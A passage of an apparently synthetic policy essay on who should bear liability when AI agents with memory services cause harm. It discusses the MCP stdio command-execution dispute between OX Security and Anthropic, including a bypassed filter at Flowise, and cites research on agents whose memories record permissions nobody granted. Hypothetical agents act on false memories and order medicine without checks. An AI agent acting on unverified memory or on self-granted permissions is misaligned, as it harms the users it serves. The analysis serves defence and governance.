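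Strict liability gives a memory provider a reason to ask how agents will use its service. Shavell's *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* explains that a party that pays only when it is careless has no reason to limit a risky activity once it has taken proper care. Under strict liability, the provider would also pay for the $200,000 of losses that testing cannot prevent, so it might refuse agents that order medicine without a person's approval.

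If the provider is liable, charging higher fees is a reasonable way for it to pay for a cheap precaution. Here, each customer would pay $400 more a year for a test that prevents $1,600 in losses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model in which making the upstream provider liable can raise its fees without changing safety investment or profits. But in that model the downstream companies are the ones that invest in safety, while here the provider can take the precaution itself.

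The missing slash is a harder case because the software firm made the mistake, but the provider could have prevented it more cheaply by adding the slash automatically. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, that could be enough to make the provider pay the whole loss. Dividing the loss seems better, because it gives both a reason to be careful. The provider should answer for an unsafe default, and the software firm for ignoring a documented instruction.

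### When the developer chose to save a web page

Suppose the search worked, but the software firm had set the agent to save claims from web pages. The agent saved a false review about aspirin, and months later it ordered the remedy.

In this case, customers can guard against false memories for much less than the provider can. Suppose that 50 of the provider's 500 customers run agents that can order medicine or spend money. Each could spend $2,000 to stop its agent from saving web pages or acting on them, for a total of $100,000. Checking every saved claim might cost the provider $4 million a year and would still miss plausible falsehoods. The provider could block web pages for everyone, but other customers' research agents need them.

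The developer also has more control and knowledge in this case. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) notes that in current systems a developer decides what to save, how to summarise it and what to retrieve. Only the software firm and the home-care company knew that this agent would buy medicine based on its memories. The software firm should therefore bear most of the final loss, and the home-care company should bear a share if it knew that nobody checked the orders.

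The provider would still be responsible for anything that kept the firm from protecting itself. If the provider's service saved web pages by default, or discarded a claim's source so that "a reviewer claims this is safe" became "this is safe", the firm could not easily have filtered out the record. Storing the source is a precaution the provider can take once for all its customers.

This answer could change as the technology does. *Memory as Middleware* presents the developer's control as a weakness and argues for memory as shared infrastructure with its own policies and audit controls. If providers start deciding what to save and trust, they should take on more of the liability.

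### OX Security, Anthropic and MCP's default

In April 2026 a similar argument began over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created. An agent's software can start an MCP server on its own machine through a connection called stdio, by giving the operating system a command to run. The security company OX Security found that the official development kits run any command they receive, even one that does not start an MCP server. In that case the developer sees an error, but only after the command has run. If an application lets a stranger supply the command, the stranger can take over the machine.

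OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this an architectural flaw that every developer who uses the kits inherits. The figures in the title measure possible exposure, not the number of victims. OX ran commands on six live platforms, including one belonging to Letta, which offers agents with long-term memory. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that a logged-in user could run commands on Letta's production servers.

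Anthropic disagreed that this was a flaw. Its reply, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, was "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes another statement to OX, that the behaviour is not a valid vulnerability because the user must explicitly approve the change to a file. That argument fits a code editor that asks for its user's approval first, but not a public web application that accepts commands from anyone who connects.

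The protocol's own documents support Anthropic on what developers should have known. The Model Context Protocol project's security policy warns that a malicious local server can run any code once someone starts it, and that the stdio connection is not a sandbox (a restricted area that contains damage). The security firm Cantina points out that the project's guidance also calls for consent, transparency and sandboxing when an application sets up a local server.

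The best defence of Anthropic's position is *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026), written by the co-founder of another security company. Hirschberg accepts that OX's research is real and that the affected applications had bugs. But he lists many ordinary programming tools that also run commands from a settings file. Jupyter, an everyday tool for data scientists, has done so for about a decade. Some of these tools ask for no approval, while the MCP applications he compares them with ask the user to approve each server. In his view, a program that runs a command from its settings is working as intended, and the flaw is letting untrusted input reach those settings.

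OX told ITPro that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them cannot each be expected to discover the danger. OX's results support this. When it published them, it marked only three of the ten affected products on its list as patched. Another product, Flowise, had already tried to filter dangerous commands, but OX got past the filter in one step.

The Flowise case is also evidence against one of OX's own proposals, a built-in list of permitted commands. Flowise had such a list, but a permitted program could launch others. In TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, OX researcher Moshe Siman Tov Bustan explained a better proposal, which was to block arbitrary commands by default. Developers who needed them could set a flag with a name that makes the danger clear. This would keep the flexibility that the protocol's defenders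 value, but existing programs would need changing.

Both sides can be right, because behaviour that everyone intended can still be a poor default. Changing the official kits once would probably take less effort than relying on every developer to read the policy, so OX is right about the default on the least-cost argument. Hirschberg is right that an application's maker should answer for passing a stranger's text to a kit, and a flag would make that carelessness easier to prove.

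Making the protocol's maker pay for every resulting break-in would go too far. The maker cannot see the applications that use the protocol or charge for their risks, and it may be hard to identify. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic gave MCP to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, a month before OX first contacted the company. It would be more reasonable to require the maker to ship safe defaults and to fix them after a credible warning.

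The model's maker is in a similar position. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) treats safety as a responsibility shared by model providers and agent builders, who must build resilient systems around imperfect models. If customer 41's aspirin record was in the prompt and the model ignored it, the model's maker could have trained it to make fewer errors of that kind for everyone, but only the software firm could have added a fixed rule that blocks aspirin for this customer.

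### What marketplaces should answer for

OX also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 MCP marketplaces. Nine published it without a security review, but GitHub rejected it. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* takes GitHub's rejection as proof that such checks are possible.

The most specific proposal for marketplaces comes from a technologist who works on platform governance. Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, writing for Tech Policy Press, imagines a finance team that installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later a supplier complains that a confidential attachment has leaked, and nobody can show which extension ran or what it sent. Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace is not ready to distribute extensions at scale unless its own records answer four questions. The questions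 also work well for a memory service:

| Question | For the ordering skill | For the memory service |
|---|---|---|
| What ran? | The skill's version and hash | The search or update, with its time |
| What access did it have? | The supplier account | The customer path that the request named |
| What did it change? | The order it placed | The records it wrote, altered or deleted |
| When did it stop? | When the agent last could use it | When the provider switched off the faulty function |

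Bouzoukas would require marketplaces to verify publishers, disclose each extension's access in plain language, restrict risky actions by default and give users a readable history. Marketplaces would also need a working kill switch for extensions and a stated deadline for removing abusive ones and notifying users. Each marketplace would publish the share of its extensions with verified publishers and clear disclosures, and the time it takes to disable a bad one. Independent reviewers could check samples against the logs. Consumer-protection agencies could enforce these duties, and public bodies could write them into their purchasing contracts.

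Most of this is sensible, but a marketplace often cannot do all of it alone. The kill switch works only if the agent's software checks for withdrawn plugins. That software is also better placed to keep the activity record, because sending every action to the marketplace would give it a great deal of private information. The marketplace should answer for publishers, versions and withdrawals, and the agent's maker should answer for the activity record.

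A marketplace should share the loss caused by its own failures, such as continuing to offer a skill after a credible warning. It should not have to pay for a mix-up inside a memory service merely because it listed the service's client library.

### Why volunteers should stay exempt

If volunteers wrote the faulty search, they may be able to fix it at the lowest cost, since one correction reaches every user. A simple version of the least-cost argument would make them liable. But Shavell's point about the level of activity is a reason not to. Strict liability discourages an activity as well as making it safer, and volunteers who earn nothing from their code can avoid the risk completely by no longer publishing it, which would hurt everyone who uses it.

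Volunteers who publish free code have no income from it to pay for testing, and European law exempts them from liability for this kind of reason. A software firm that earns money from the code should test it or pay someone to maintain it. A company that releases a free library to attract customers for its paid service differs from a volunteer because it can recover the cost of testing from those customers.

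The exemption works only if commercial firms don't use it to pass their own work to volunteers. Assured (2026) criticises Anthropic's response to OX, arguing that the company pushed responsibility for securing MCP onto the wider open-source community.

### Accidents with more than one cause

One accident can involve several failures. In their repair tests, Chen and colleagues counted retrieving the wrong person's record as a different memory failure from acting on a remembered statement without enough checking. Customer 41's accident involved both. The search returned customer 417's record, and then the agent ordered medicine without comparing it with the care file. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, argues that such failures cannot be isolated by type, because an error in one kind of memory spreads into others.

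That makes blame harder to divide, but records can still help. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) studied agents whose memories recorded permissions nobody had given. The researchers replayed the saved memory after each batch of messages and compared it with a separate ledger of real permissions. The first lasting disagreement showed where the error had entered. When the error came from the agent's own notes, the agent had nearly always mistaken a refusal, an order or a request passed to someone else for permission.

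The home-care company could do the same with its care file to find the day a false allergy entered a customer's memory. But an investigator would need the search log to explain the mix-up between customers 41 and 417.

If the log is missing, dividing the loss by percentage of fault takes a lot of guesswork. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases. The study also tests a rule that makes a defendant liable for the whole loss once its share of fault reaches 51%. Under that rule, with no record of the search, one percentage point could decide whether the software firm pays a bankrupt provider's share.

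*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a method modelled on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted sites. Each contributor would pay a share unless it could prove it owed less. Superfund can be harsher, since a court may hold one polluter liable for the entire clean-up. The proposed method suits the memory case because it rewards whoever kept good logs. If the software firm's log shows a correct path and the provider has no log, the provider should bear the loss. If neither kept a log, they could split the loss equally. Customer 41 should not have to wait while they settle their shares, so both should be jointly liable to her.

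The same paper suggests pooled funds for harms whose cause nobody can establish. The American vaccine compensation fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements, without a finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A fund could help someone who could otherwise sue only volunteers or bankrupt firms. But if every provider paid the same contribution, a careless provider would save nothing by improving, so the fund should supplement liability rather than replace it.

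### Whether small providers could afford it

With 500 customers paying $500 a month, the hypothetical provider earns $3 million a year. Two claims of $500,000 would take a third of that, which could easily ruin it. Insurance would spread the cost of claims over regular premiums. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that high-risk providers of agents might have to hold insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside for claims, before they are certified. Memory providers could face the same requirement when their customers' agents handle medicine or money.

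Suppose an insurer charges $300,000 a year to cover the $200,000 in losses that remain after testing. The premium and the test together cost the provider $500,000, so it raises each customer's fee by $1,000 a year. Customers would otherwise lose an average of $2,000 each to accidents. Insurance is therefore affordable in this example, if the policy covers physical injury from a fault that involved no attack. An insurer that required test results before offering cover would also give the provider a reason to keep testing.

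A start-up with 50 customers would find this much harder, because a $200,000 test would take two-thirds of its $300,000 revenue. Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can protect large firms, especially if compliance comes to mean buying a proprietary badge. But he argues that small marketplaces can also verify publishers, keep records and notify users, and that outsiders can check this without special access. His argument is convincing for record-keeping but less so for thorough testing, which does not cost much less for a firm with fewer customers.

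Small providers could share an openly published test, which would reduce each one's costs. They could also refuse to serve agents that make medical decisions until they can afford the test and the insurance. Exempting small providers from paying injured people would be worse, because a wrong record from a small company does just as much harm.

### A safe harbour for verified disclosure

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if it follows a set procedure. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* recommends safe harbours for diligent firms, alongside guaranteed compensation in high-impact areas. A memory provider might qualify by disclosing how its service separates and deletes records. Qualifying would help a careful small firm estimate its costs.

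Disclosure can become an excuse. Anthropic responded to OX Security's first report by updating its security guidance to say that developers should use stdio connections with caution. OX's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* argues that replies of this kind shifted the risk to users instead of removing it. A warning is useful to someone who can act on it, but Customer 41 could do nothing with a notice that path names need a final slash.

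Verification deals with part of this problem. The inference providers that lost their zero-retention labels had made promises buyers could not check, and a safe harbour based on those promises would have protected companies with intruders in their systems. An independent tester should confirm the disclosure regularly and after major changes to the service. Even then, complete immunity would be a mistake, because a provider that passed would have no reason to fix anything the test did not cover.

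A narrower safe harbour could work. It would cap what developers could recover from a provider, perhaps at $250,000 per accident, if the provider had passed the tests, carried insurance, kept search logs and reported faults promptly. That cap is twice the amount at which testing becomes worthwhile in the example. Customer 41 could still claim her whole loss from either company. The provider would lose the protection if it hid a known fault or could not produce the logs.

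*Always-On Agents* points out that a permanent log of where memories came from helps with accountability but makes it harder to honour a request for deletion. For searches, the provider could log the record's number, the path the software requested and the time, without the text. When customer 417 asked the company to erase the note about her allergies, the provider could delete the text and keep, for a limited period, the evidence that it had sent her record to somebody else's agent.
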